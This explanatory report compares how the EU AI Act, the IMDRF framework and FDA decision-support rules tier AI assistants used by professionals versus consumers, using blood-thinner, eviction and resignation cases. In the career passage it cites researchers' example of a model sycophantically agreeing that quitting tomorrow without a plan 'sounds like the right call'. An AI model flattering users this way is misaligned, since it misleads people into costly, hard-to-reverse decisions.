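# Risk tiers for AI assistants: tools that a professional reviews and advice given straight to consumers

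## What a risk tier is, and what can decide it

A risk tier is a group of AI uses that carry the same duties. Lawmakers, regulators and companies sort uses into tiers to demand more care where a mistake would do more harm. A company with a product in a high tier may have to test it, document it, keep records and make sure that people oversee it. If the product is in a low tier, the company may have few duties beyond those in ordinary law. The European Union's AI Act has a tier named "high-risk", regulators of medical software have their own risk classes, and AI companies attach extra conditions to some uses of their models.

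Risk tiers sort AI systems by kind of use, before anyone has seen a particular case. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the EU's legislators and the European Commission based the Act's tiers on an abstract assessment of risk. They left part of the judging of concrete risk to the provider, who makes an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it in its own work. Tiers let a company know its duties before it launches a product. But a harmless product can land in a strict tier because its description matches an entry on a list, and a dangerous one can be left out because nobody thought to list it.

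AI assistants, products that answer questions or carry out tasks in conversation, are harder to sort into tiers because the same assistant can be used in different ways. A doctor may have an assistant draft a note and then correct the draft before it enters the patient's record. Here the assistant is a professionally reviewed tool, meaning that its output goes to a qualified person who decides what to pass on or do. A patient may ask the same assistant a question at home and act on the reply. This is consumer advice, a recommendation about a person's own life that goes straight to that person to act on. Regulators and companies have reached quite different answers on whether the two belong in different tiers, and on what grounds.

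### Model, assistant and deployment context

People use "the AI" to mean several things that a risk scheme has to distinguish. The model is the trained AI before a company builds it into a product, and the assistant is that product. A general-purpose assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is one that its provider offers for any task. The deployment context is who uses the product, for what purpose and in what setting, and who checks the output before it takes effect.

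The factors that could decide a risk tier can vary freely within one assistant, as ChatGPT shows. When OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a health feature, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users could have a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only some users would connect their medical records. One person might use ChatGPT to prepare questions for a doctor's appointment, and another to decide whether to make one.

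*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for tiering the AI agents that organisations build for themselves, shows how context can change an assistant's tier. One of its worked examples is a knowledge assistant that looks things up in a company's documents and summarises them. The assistant scores 1 on every risk dimension except persistence, because it remembers what happened earlier in the session, and data sensitivity, because it may have access to internal documents. Its total score is 14, an average of 1.17, and it falls in Tier 2, medium risk. If it also remembers each user between sessions and works with legally regulated data, those same two dimensions raise it to Tier 3, high risk, though the model could be identical. The framework recommends that organisations score each specific system rather than assume a tier from the type of assistant.

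### Features that can set the tier

The most obvious feature for deciding a risk tier is the possible harm, including what it concerns, how bad it could be and whether anyone could undo it. Rule-makers often use subject matter as a crude proxy for severity because subjects are easy to list. OpenAI's examples of health questions include building a healthier routine, which is much less risky than changing the dose of a drug that prevents strokes, though both count as "health".

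A risk tier can also depend on who receives the output, because the same text can be more likely to harm one reader than another. Suppose an assistant recommends skipping the morning dose of a medicine. A dentist who reads this can ask which medicine and which procedure the advice applies to. A patient may not know that either matters, and so may see no reason to doubt the advice.

A related question is whether a qualified person can stop an error. Human review here means that someone who can change or reject the output checks it before it takes effect. The reviewer needs the knowledge to recognise a mistake and the time to look for it, so a signature alone is not enough. Even a competent reviewer may have automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. A scheme that lowers the tier whenever a professional is present therefore relies on professionals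 to review the output properly, and experiments can test whether they do.

Lawyers tend to favour basing the tier on intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. This gives a company control over its own duties, which is fair to the company but is also the weakness of the approach. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) states that Claude is not designed to provide medical guidance or professional care. The same study found users asking it about medication doses, infant care, immigration pathways and credit card debt. If the tier depends on stated purpose, a provider can lower it with a disclaimer even when users' behaviour doesn't change. But if it depends on actual use, the provider is responsible for uses it told people to avoid. Neither rule is obviously right, and a general-purpose assistant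 makes the choice unavoidable because its provider offers it for almost any use.

### Decisions about a person and advice to a person

A bank can use AI to decide whether to give someone a loan, and that person can ask an assistant whether to take it. Both uses concern credit, so a list of risky subjects may group them together, but they go wrong in different ways.

In the bank's case, an institution holds the power. The applicant did not choose the system and may never see its output. The main worry is unfair treatment, and the natural remedies are an explanation, an appeal and an official who can overturn the result. An employer who uses AI to rank job applicants raises the same concerns. These remedies do little for someone who asks an assistant about her own life, since she is free to ignore the answer and has nobody to appeal to. The risk for her is that the answer is wrong, or only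 what she wants to hear, and that nobody checks it before she acts on it.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's list of high-risk uses can be broken down into purpose, AI capability, deployer and subject (the person the system affects). That description suits the bank well because the bank and the applicant are different parties. When someone seeks advice for herself, she is both the user and the person affected, so a rule that protects one from the other hardly applies.

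Human review also serves a different purpose when the advice goes straight to a consumer. A loan officer who checks an automated decision protects the applicant from the bank's mistake, but a reviewer placed between an adult and the advice she asked for is partly protecting her from her own decision, which needs further justification. Restricting the assistant may also leave her without advice. A loan applicant who isn't scored automatically still gets a decision from a person, while someone who can't get advice from an assistant may get none. Anthropic's researchers found that some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

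Professionally reviewed tools are more like advice than like the bank's kind of decision. When a doctor uses an assistant to work out what to recommend, the patient can usually still decline. The doctor adds a check on the recommendation before the patient hears it.

### How many people ask

Many people now get health advice straight from AI assistants. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports, from a representative survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor. That last group consults the assistant before any professional, and its answer influences whether they see one.

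The wording of a question affects such figures a good deal. When Pew Research Center asked about getting "medical advice" in February 2026, only 20% reported doing so (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Use may have grown in four months, but it seems likely that many people who ask a chatbot about their lab results do not think of the reply as advice. Rule-makers have the same difficulty separating general information from tailored advice, a recommendation that fits one person's circumstances.

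Anthropic's researchers defined personal advice narrowly. They sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and counted only those in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. This included questions such as "Should I…?" but excluded requests for general information. About 6% of the conversations met the definition. Of these, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. These shares are rough because an automated classifier sorted the conversations and Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public.

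In a British survey run in December 2025 and January 2026 by the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, 16.3% of the 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot for help with it (JUSTICE, *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*). Only 6% of those users relied on the chatbot alone, but chatbot users were less likely than other people to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%). A Gallup poll from the spring of 2026 found that about one in five Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year had turned to AI (ABC News, *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance*, 2026).

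### Three test questions

Rules are easier to compare when they all classify the same cases. Each of the three cases below has one version for a professional and one for a consumer.

| Question | Professional version | Consumer version |
|---|---|---|
| Should a patient stop a blood thinner before a tooth extraction? | A dentist asks an assistant, checks the reply against the patient's history and clinical guidance, and then instructs the patient. | The patient asks at home the evening before, and takes or skips the dose. |
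| How should a tenant answer an eviction notice? | A legal aid lawyer has an assistant draft the response, corrects it and files it. | The tenant describes the papers to an assistant and follows its suggestion. |
| Should someone leave their job? | A career coach has an assistant prepare options and chooses which to raise with the client. | The employee asks, and then resigns or stays. |

The usual advice is to keep taking blood thinners when having a tooth pulled. The drugs prevent clots in people prone to them, so a patient who stops risks a stroke or a heart attack. Bleeding from a tooth socket is more visible but easier to manage, with pressure or stitches. The American Dental Association's *Oral Anticoagulant and Antiplatelet Medications and Dental Procedures* concludes that the risks of stopping the older drugs far outweigh those of prolonged bleeding. It also concludes that most patients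 on the newer drugs need no change, though the evidence for this is more limited.

The exceptions make this a hard question for an assistant. *Management of Dental Patients Taking Anticoagulants or Antiplatelet Drugs* (2022), from the Scottish Dental Clinical Effectiveness Programme (SDCEP), advises dentists to treat patients on the newer drugs without interruption when the procedure carries a low risk of bleeding complications. When the risk is higher, a patient on apixaban or dabigatran should miss the morning dose, and a patient on rivaroxaban or edoxaban should delay it. Patients with metal heart valves or coronary stents, or with a clot in the lungs or deep veins in the last three months, should not interrupt treatment. A good answer therefore needs the name of the drug, the type of procedure and the patient's history, and a patient typing a one-line question may supply none of them.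 The two bodies also disagree on who is qualified to decide. The American Dental Association wants the patient's physician consulted on any change, while SDCEP gives dentists a rule they can apply themselves. Patients were making this decision alone before they had chatbots. A clinician writing for McGill University describes people who had already stopped their blood thinner when they arrived for an extraction.

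A tenant can lose an eviction case by missing a procedural step. In California, a landlord first gives the tenant a written notice with the reason for the eviction, according to Tulare County Superior Court's *Unlawful Detainer Answer* (2024). The same court's *Unlawful Detainer* (2026) explains that a summons and complaint mean the landlord has started a court case. A frightened tenant may well call either one "an eviction notice". Once the case has begun, the tenant has ten days to file a formal Answer. Legal Services of Northern California's *Answer Packet* (2025) warns that from the eleventh day the landlord can ask for a default and, if the court grants it, win the whole case. If a tenant has received a summons and an assistant helps them write a persuasive letter to the landlord instead of an Answer, the tenant could lose their home by following advice that reads well.

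Tenants often lose this way. Among available records, the California Budget & Policy Center found that over 46% of California eviction cases end in default judgment, and that 96% of those defaults happen because the tenant did not answer the filing. Martin and von Geldern (2026), in *No Right to Counsel*, studied 970 eviction cases in Washington State and found that a tenant's written response to the summons strongly predicted whether the tenant got a lawyer. This is a correlation, and tenants who respond may also be better at finding help, but it suggests that tenants often have to act before a professional is there to review what they do. A rule that relies on a lawyer's review would not cover the stage at which many tenants lose their cases.

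Nobody needs a licence to advise a friend or a client to leave a job. Parts of the decision may involve employment law or pensions, but there is no equivalent of the dental guidance to check the answer against. The right answer depends heavily on what the person wants, but an assistant can still clearly get it wrong. Anthropic's researchers give the example of a model agreeing that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", which they class as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing too readily with the user. Losing an income can be as serious and as hard to reverse as many legal or medical harms. A career coach who reviews the assistant's suggestions may or may not have good judgment, and a rule that lowers the tier for review by a "qualified" person would first have to define what qualifies someone to give this advice.

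## The EU AI Act: a list of uses, where human review does not lower the tier

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI systems into tiers mainly by the use their providers intend. The Act requires that people be able to oversee every high-risk system, but a provider cannot move a system out of the high-risk tier by promising that someone will check its output.

The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The top level consists of nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and AI that harmfully manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. An assistant built to push lonely users into ruinous purchases might come under these bans, but ordinary bad advice would not. The next level is high-risk systems, which companies may sell if the provider manages the risks, tests for accuracy, keeps technical documentation and makes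 human oversight possible. The third level is systems with transparency duties. These include chatbots, whose providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Most other systems carry no specific duties. General-purpose models have separate rules.

A system can be high-risk by two routes. The product route covers AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under the product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, which cover lifts, toys and medical devices, among other things. The list route covers uses named in Annex III, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A use that is not on the list cannot be high-risk by this route, however much harm it might do.

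### Dates and guidelines

Neither route applies yet, because the EU postponed both through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (White & Case, 2026). The start date for the list route (Annex III uses) moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the start date for the product route (Annex I products) moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The bans and the transparency duties already apply.

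The delay came about partly because the technical standards were late, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act, so without standards companies have to work out for themselves how to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard for the high-risk rules, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

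The main guide to which systems are high-risk is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission has said it will adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's blog post. As of early December, the text still appears to be a draft. The final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, expects it to shape how national authorities read the classification rules from 2027 onwards.

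### Why a reviewer does not change the tier

The European Commission starts from the system's intended purpose. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable uses outside that purpose. The provider classifies its own system before launch, and national authorities supervise. For example, software for ranking job applicants is high-risk on the day it goes on sale, even if no employer has bought it.

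The tier depends on the system's purpose, so the European Commission concludes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". One example is a tool that scores candidates and lists the top five. Recruiters can override every ranking, but the tool is still high-risk because the scores are a primary input to their decision. Another example is a background-check system that marks some applicants as high risk. Human review is formally part of the process, but employers may drop the marked applicants before a caseworker opens their files.

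The Act instead makes human oversight one of the duties that come with the high-risk tier. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. The deployer must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. US medical software law takes nearly the opposite approach, exempting some tools because a clinician can review the basis for their recommendations.

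There is a good argument for the Commission's position. If human review lowered the tier, a provider could avoid most of its duties by writing in the manual that a person must approve each output. The duties that make review workable, such as explaining the system's limits and keeping logs, would then disappear where everyone was relying on the reviewer. The drawback is that a system carries the same duties whether an expert checks its output line by line or a tired official approves it with little scrutiny.

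### The four exemptions

Human review can still affect a system's tier indirectly. Under Article 6(3), a system with a purpose on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it performs one of four kinds of minor task, on the reasoning that such a system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission reads these exemptions narrowly, and some of its examples differ only slightly.

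| Exempt task | An example that qualifies | A similar case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Checking a job applicant's bar membership against the official register | Labelling the documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Proofreading a judgment that a judge has drafted | Checking a person's decision and offering a substantially different one |
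| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Looking for inconsistencies in completed benefit decisions | Looking for inconsistencies in hiring while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |
| Preparing for an assessment | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the claim |

The system that evaluates recruiters is not exempt because it profiles them, and profiling rules out all four exemptions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or finances. Many assistants that tailor their output to an individual could be ineligible for the same reason, if their purpose is on the list.

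The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies. It has to write down its reasons before launch and enter the system in a public EU database. An authority can order corrections and impose penalties if it finds that a provider misclassified a system to get around the rules.

Human review does count when a provider has to show that a task is minor. The European Commission would exempt a chatbot that gives a benefits official facts about an applicant, such as their age, partly because the official has to review the information before deciding. It would also exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for the official, on the same condition. But a chatbot that answers the official's legal questions about the applicant's claim is high-risk, even though the official remains responsible for the decision. Review can therefore support an exemption for a tool that supplies information,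 but not for one that explains what the information means for the case.

This distinction is weaker than it looks, because a summary that omits a symptom can change a decision just as a bad recommendation can, and an official who has a summary has less reason to read the full report. The Commission is also stricter elsewhere in the draft, where it suggests that a tool summarising the key arguments of a hearing for a judge might be high-risk.

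A provider cannot avoid the high-risk tier by dividing a system into parts that look harmless. Where several AI components work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, the European Commission treats them as one system. Its example is a system for judges who handle many similar claims. One component extracts the facts and groups similar cases, another searches earlier decisions, and a third proposes text for the ruling. The component that extracts facts could be exempt if it stood alone, but the combination is high-risk. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate with one another. A procedural component keeps its exemption only if it is separable and does not materially influence the decision.

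The rule on combined systems matters for assistants because one conversation can easily go from looking up a rule to applying it. If a benefits office buys an assistant designed to do both, the assistant is a high-risk system, even if staff mostly use it to look things up.

### Assistants marketed for everything

A general-purpose assistant has no single intended use, so a test based on intended purpose does not fit it well. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies particularly where the system is capable of such uses and people could be expected to try them.

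A disclaimer alone would not keep an assistant out of the high-risk tier. Suppose a company's terms of service forbid using its assistant for hiring, but its website shows a recruiter using the assistant to rank CVs. Under paragraph 12, the assistant stays in the high-risk tier because the company promotes a use that its terms exclude. To move the assistant out of that tier, the company would have to describe the limits clearly and concretely, and repeat them in all its materials.

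Some rule of this kind seems necessary. Without one, a company could avoid the high-risk tier by being vague about what its product is for, and a specialised hiring tool would face heavier duties than a general assistant that ranked CVs just as well.

But providers and their lawyers have good grounds to object. The Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider has specified, and a company that says nothing about hiring has not specified it as a use. The Act also separates intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, whereas paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to help decide what the purpose is. The European Commission is also less strict about capability elsewhere in the draft, where it writes that software for comparing tenders does not become high-risk merely because it could in theory be used to judge a self-employed bidder.

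They can also draw an argument from the Digital Omnibus, which added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this and systems that would foreseeably do it because they lack adequate safeguards. A lawyer could argue that the legislators were explicit when they wanted to reach beyond a provider's intentions, and that they made no such change to the definition of intended purpose.

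There is also the practical objection that the duties for high-risk systems assume a definite use. A provider can measure how accurately a tool ranks applicants for nursing jobs, but it's much harder to define accuracy for an assistant that can attempt nearly every listed use.

The objections based on the Act's wording look strong. But a company that advertises an assistant for any task has stated the assistant's purpose, and a court might reasonably hold the company to that statement.

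If paragraph 12 stays in the final version, its main effect will probably be on how companies write their policies. A provider can keep its assistant out of the tier by excluding only the uses listed in Annex III. It doesn't need to exclude questions about eviction notices or resignations. Paragraph 12 therefore gives companies a strong reason to forbid using their assistants to screen job applicants, but hardly any reason to change how the assistants advise the public.

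If a customer goes ahead with an excluded use anyway, Article 25 moves the provider's duties to whoever changed the purpose. If a benefits office used a general-purpose assistant to assess claims after the company behind it had clearly excluded that use, the office could itself become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then be responsible for testing and documenting a product it did not build. The same can happen to a business that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

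### What the list leaves out

The list covers tools used by institutions that make decisions about people, but mostly not similar tools used by the people affected. A tool that analyses the facts of a case and suggests to a judge how the law applies is high-risk. Such a tool falls outside the list when a party or their lawyer uses it because, as the European Commission explains, neither acts on behalf of a judicial authority.

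Credit works the same way. A bank's system for scoring loan applicants is high-risk, but an assistant that tells applicants how their answers might affect their chance of approval is not high-risk if it plays no part in the scoring.

The Commission classes an AI system as high-risk when an employment agency uses it to suggest suitable vacancies to jobseekers, with caseworkers using the output. It does not class a tool as high-risk when a candidate uses it herself to rank vacancies, because she starts and manages the use, outside the employer's control. The stricter tier therefore applies to the tool with professional review, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the tiers were meant to protect people from unchecked advice.

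The list comes closest to consumer advice in emergency care. One of the European Commission's high-risk examples is a crisis triage chatbot that assesses how severe and urgent a person's situation is when they contact an emergency mental health service. The person in distress talks directly to the AI, and a wrong assessment could lead to the wrong response. But the chatbot is on the list because it helps a service decide whom to help first. If the same person writes to a general-purpose assistant, it is not sorting calls for a service, so it carries only transparency duties unless paragraph 12 brings it into the high-risk tier.

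A chatbot that a court offers to the public can also fall outside the high-risk tier. The Commission's example is an assistant on a court's website that informs visitors about procedural steps, required documents, deadlines and available remedies. It is not on the list because it does not help a judge to interpret the facts or the law. Yet a tenant in California who gets a deadline wrong can lose an eviction case by default, and a tenant in some EU countries may face a similar risk. A wrong answer from the chatbot could do as much harm as a poor tool used by a judge.

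### Why the list follows institutional decisions

The legislators' concerns help explain the gaps. In its overview, the European Commission explains that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone was treated unfairly, for example in hiring or in an application for public benefits. According to the draft guidelines, recruitment is on the list partly because employers have more power and information than candidates, and credit scoring because it often determines who can get essential services.

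In one example in the draft, consumers use an online platform to find self-employed workers for various tasks, and AI ranks the workers. The European Commission classes the system as high-risk because the ranking affects the workers' livelihoods. Its reasoning does not include the risk that a consumer ends up with someone incompetent.

The Act's division of duties between providers and deployers also suits institutions better than consumers. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, a person who uses an assistant for purely personal reasons is not a deployer. This exemption makes sense, because a patient cannot reasonably be expected to train in oversight before asking about her pills. But it means that when someone asks for advice at home, nobody has the deployer's duty to assign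 a competent overseer, and any protection under the Act has to come from the provider.

The approach is defensible because a loan applicant cannot avoid the bank's system, whereas a person who asks an assistant for advice can ignore the answer (see section 1). The Act also leaves consumer protection and product safety law in place, so unlisted uses still face some regulation. However, a tier for serious risks to health, safety and fundamental rights should not depend so heavily on whether an institution is making a decision, because bad advice about a medicine can injure someone without any institution being involved.

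The Commission has to review the list every year and can add new uses without new legislation, but Article 7 allows additions only within the eight existing areas. Advice to the public about medicines or tenancies does not fit easily into any of them, although someone might argue that health advice belongs under essential services. Adding such advice might therefore need new legislation.

### How medical device law catches some health advice

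Some AI systems that give health advice can be high-risk under the Act's product rules. According to the European Commission, the AI must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product. An AI system counts as a product if its provider sells it independently and gives it its own purpose, and if one of those laws covers it directly. Under EU medical device law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease.

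A symptom-checking app could meet both conditions, and so could software that advises patients about their medication. The user can be a doctor or a patient, because the European Commission states that products for consumers are not excluded. The product route is therefore the main way for consumer advice to become high-risk under the Act. The advice becomes high-risk because the software is medical, though, not because the user has nobody to check it.

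The product route's second condition is that the product must require outside assessment. EU product laws require this for products that are complex or carry greater risks, and let makers assess simpler ones themselves. The AI Act uses these existing categories rather than setting its own. A wellness app that recommends more sleep may not be a medical device, and an app that is a simple device may not need an outside assessor. In either case, the app would fall outside the product route.

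Paragraph 12 is unlikely to bring general-purpose assistants in by this route. The European Commission notes that the AI Act does not extend the existing product laws to new products. Medical device law therefore determines whether an assistant is a medical device, and the maker's stated purpose also matters a great deal there. If a company consistently says that its assistant is not for diagnosis or treatment, the assistant has a fair chance of not counting as a medical device, even if many users ask about their symptoms. A company that advertises a health feature is in a weaker position, and the outcome may depend on exactly what it promises.

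The duties on medical AI may also become lighter. The Digital Omnibus allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where a product law already gives equal or better protection, and this power covers medical device law. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements and systems are affected.

### Classifying the test questions

Suppose the three test questions arose in an EU country after the high-risk rules had started to apply.

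Neither version of the question about blood thinners is on the Annex III list, so the tier depends on medical device law. An assistant sold specifically for deciding when patients should interrupt a blood thinner is probably a medical device. If it needs outside assessment, it is high-risk whether the dentist or the patient uses it, and the dentist's check does not lower the tier. A general-purpose assistant whose provider excludes medical use probably carries only transparency duties for both users. A dental practice that relies on such an assistant every day for treatment decisions may have changed the assistant's purpose and become a provider under Article 25. It is unclear whether just asking questions is enough for that, and the European Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

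Both versions of the eviction question fall outside the list, because it does not cover tools for parties, such as the tenant, or their representatives, such as the legal aid lawyer. Under paragraph 12, however, the tenant's whole assistant could count as high-risk if its provider had failed to exclude use by judges. The tenant might gain little from that. For credit scoring, the European Commission limits the compliance assessment to the high-risk purpose. If it did the same here, the provider would have to show that the assistant was fit for judges, but would not have to test its advice to tenants.

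The list also does not cover an employee's use of an assistant to decide whether to resign. Annex III does include AI for decisions about ending someone's employment, but the European Commission takes this to mean decisions by the employer. Use by a career coach whom the employee hires is not covered either. This is less certain if the employer pays for the coaching. If the provider intends the assistant's assessments to help managers decide on promotions or redundancies, the system is likely to be high-risk, and it would stay high-risk even if the coach reviewed every assessment first.

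## Medical software: stricter rules when the user is a patient

Regulators of medical software pay more attention to who uses a product than the drafters of the AI Act did. When software gives bad advice, a clinician may notice it but a patient often can't. The main international framework therefore ranks some software higher when patients use it alone, and US law exempts certain tools when they are for clinicians but regulates the same tools when they are for patients.

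### The international grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) proposes a common way to classify software that has its own medical purpose and is not part of a hardware device. The framework is not law and does not replace any country's own classes, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, still refers developers to it.

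The first of IMDRF's two factors is the state of the patient's condition. In a critical condition, accurate or timely treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious decline in health. A serious condition can also cause lasting harm, but treatment is not normally urgent, so the user has a chance to notice a mistake. A non-serious condition changes slowly and needs only minor treatment.

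The second factor is how much the information matters to the decision. Software that treats or diagnoses gives information for immediate or near-term action. Software that drives clinical management guides the next test or treatment, for example by helping someone use a medicine safely. Software that informs clinical management sets out options or collects information, but does not trigger immediate or near-term action.

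| State of the patient's condition | Informs clinical management | Drives clinical management | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Category IV software has the greatest potential impact on patients. It includes software that analyses scans of stroke patients to guide treatment, while software that stores blood pressure readings for a clinician to look at later is in Category I. A product that its maker offers for several conditions takes the highest category that applies to any of them. An assistant offered for every medical question would therefore be in or near Category IV.

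IMDRF counts a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without support from specialised professionals. This rule, which appears in a note to the definition of a serious condition, moves the software up one row and raises it by one category in every column. It does not change the category of software for non-serious or critical conditions.

One of IMDRF's examples, software that helps diabetic patients calculate an insulin dose, is in Category II because it aids the treatment of a condition that is not normally time-critical. This is hard to reconcile with the note. Under the note, the software should be in Category III if the patients have no professional support. IMDRF may have assumed that a doctor supports them, since most people on insulin have one. But it does not explain what support means, which could be anything from a clinician checking each dose to a yearly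 appointment.

### The blood-thinner question on the grid

"Serious" seems to better describe the condition of most patients who ask whether to stop a blood thinner before an extraction. A stroke could kill or disable them, but a planned extraction leaves time to decide. If an assistant advises the dentist on whether the patient should interrupt the drug, it drives clinical management and is in Category II. If it only sets out the guidance for each drug, it informs clinical management and is in Category I.

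When the patient uses the same assistant alone at home, her condition counts as critical, which puts the recommendation in Category III and the summary of the guidance in Category II. The recommendation could arguably belong in Category IV, because "skip tomorrow's dose" leads to action within hours and nobody else is involved.

These results depend on the first step. A patient with a metal heart valve, or with a clot in the last three months, could reasonably count as critical. The dentist's version would then also be in Category III, and the note would make no difference. So the grid treats the patient's version more strictly in ordinary cases but not in the most dangerous ones, where a dentist's knowledge may matter most.

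The questions about the eviction notice and the job have no medical purpose, so neither the grid nor the US rules on medical software apply to them.

### The US exemption for clinicians' tools

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some clinical decision support, software that helps with decisions about a patient's care, out of that definition. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The maker must intend the software to meet all four of these criteria:

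1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
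4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when making a decision about an individual patient.

Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, so the FDA does not review it before it goes on sale. The EU AI Act takes the opposite approach to human review.

Software for patients fails the third criterion, which covers only recommendations to health care professionals. The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Explaining the recommendations better would not change this, because the fourth criterion only matters if the software also meets the third. One of the FDA's examples is the insulin calculator that IMDRF also uses. It is a device because the user is a patient and because the dosing decision is time-critical.

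A health care professional here means someone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care. Dentists, pharmacists and nurses all count, whatever the question is about. A dentist therefore counts as a professional for questions about blood thinners, even though the American Dental Association wants the patient's physician involved in any change to them.

The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for many low-risk devices, including some for patients, a practice called enforcement discretion. It is not entirely clear which policies still apply to patients' software. The FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Yet the decision support guidance reissued on 29 January still lists the withdrawn document among the policies the FDA intends to follow for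 patients' software.

### What the clinician has to be able to check

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by telling clinicians what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of any clinical studies. With each recommendation it makes, the software should show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and whether any expected information is missing.

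Two of the FDA's examples show what this requires. Both tools rank treatments for a clinician using a database of clinical studies, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer tool identifies the full study reports, summarises how strong each study is, and picks out the studies that best match the patient. It is exempt if it meets the other three criteria. The depression tool does not provide the full reports or identify the closest studies, so it is a device.

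This criterion concerns what a clinician could check. The developer does not have to show that clinicians actually check it, although the FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests. This limit is fair because a company controls what appears on the screen but not how carefully a doctor reads it. But the exemption then assumes that clinicians do check, which researchers have tested in trials (see section 6).

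Language models make independent review harder. Older software that matches patients to a guideline can show which rule it applied. A language model can cite the guideline, but its written explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the recommendation. The clinician can still compare the recommendation with the guideline and the patient's record. That may be enough for independent review, because the FDA asks that the clinician be able to understand the basis for the recommendation, however complex the software is.

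A blood-thinner tool for dentists could probably qualify for the exemption. It would need only the name of the drug, the planned procedure and the patient's history, all of which are medical information. It could show the relevant guidance beside those details, and the dentist would normally have time to read both. The FDA already lists drug interaction warnings among the functions that can be exempt. The same tool would be a device if the developer offered it to patients.

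### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its previous guidance on the four criteria in 2022. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions not in the statute and held back new tools, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January.

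The FDA still reads the third criterion as covering software that offers options, so a tool that gives one specific directive fails it. But the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. For instance, a tool may recommend a particular antibiotic for a doctor to consider, or suggest that the doctor refer a patient with chronic back pain to a surgeon. Without this exception, developers might have to add worse options just to make a list.

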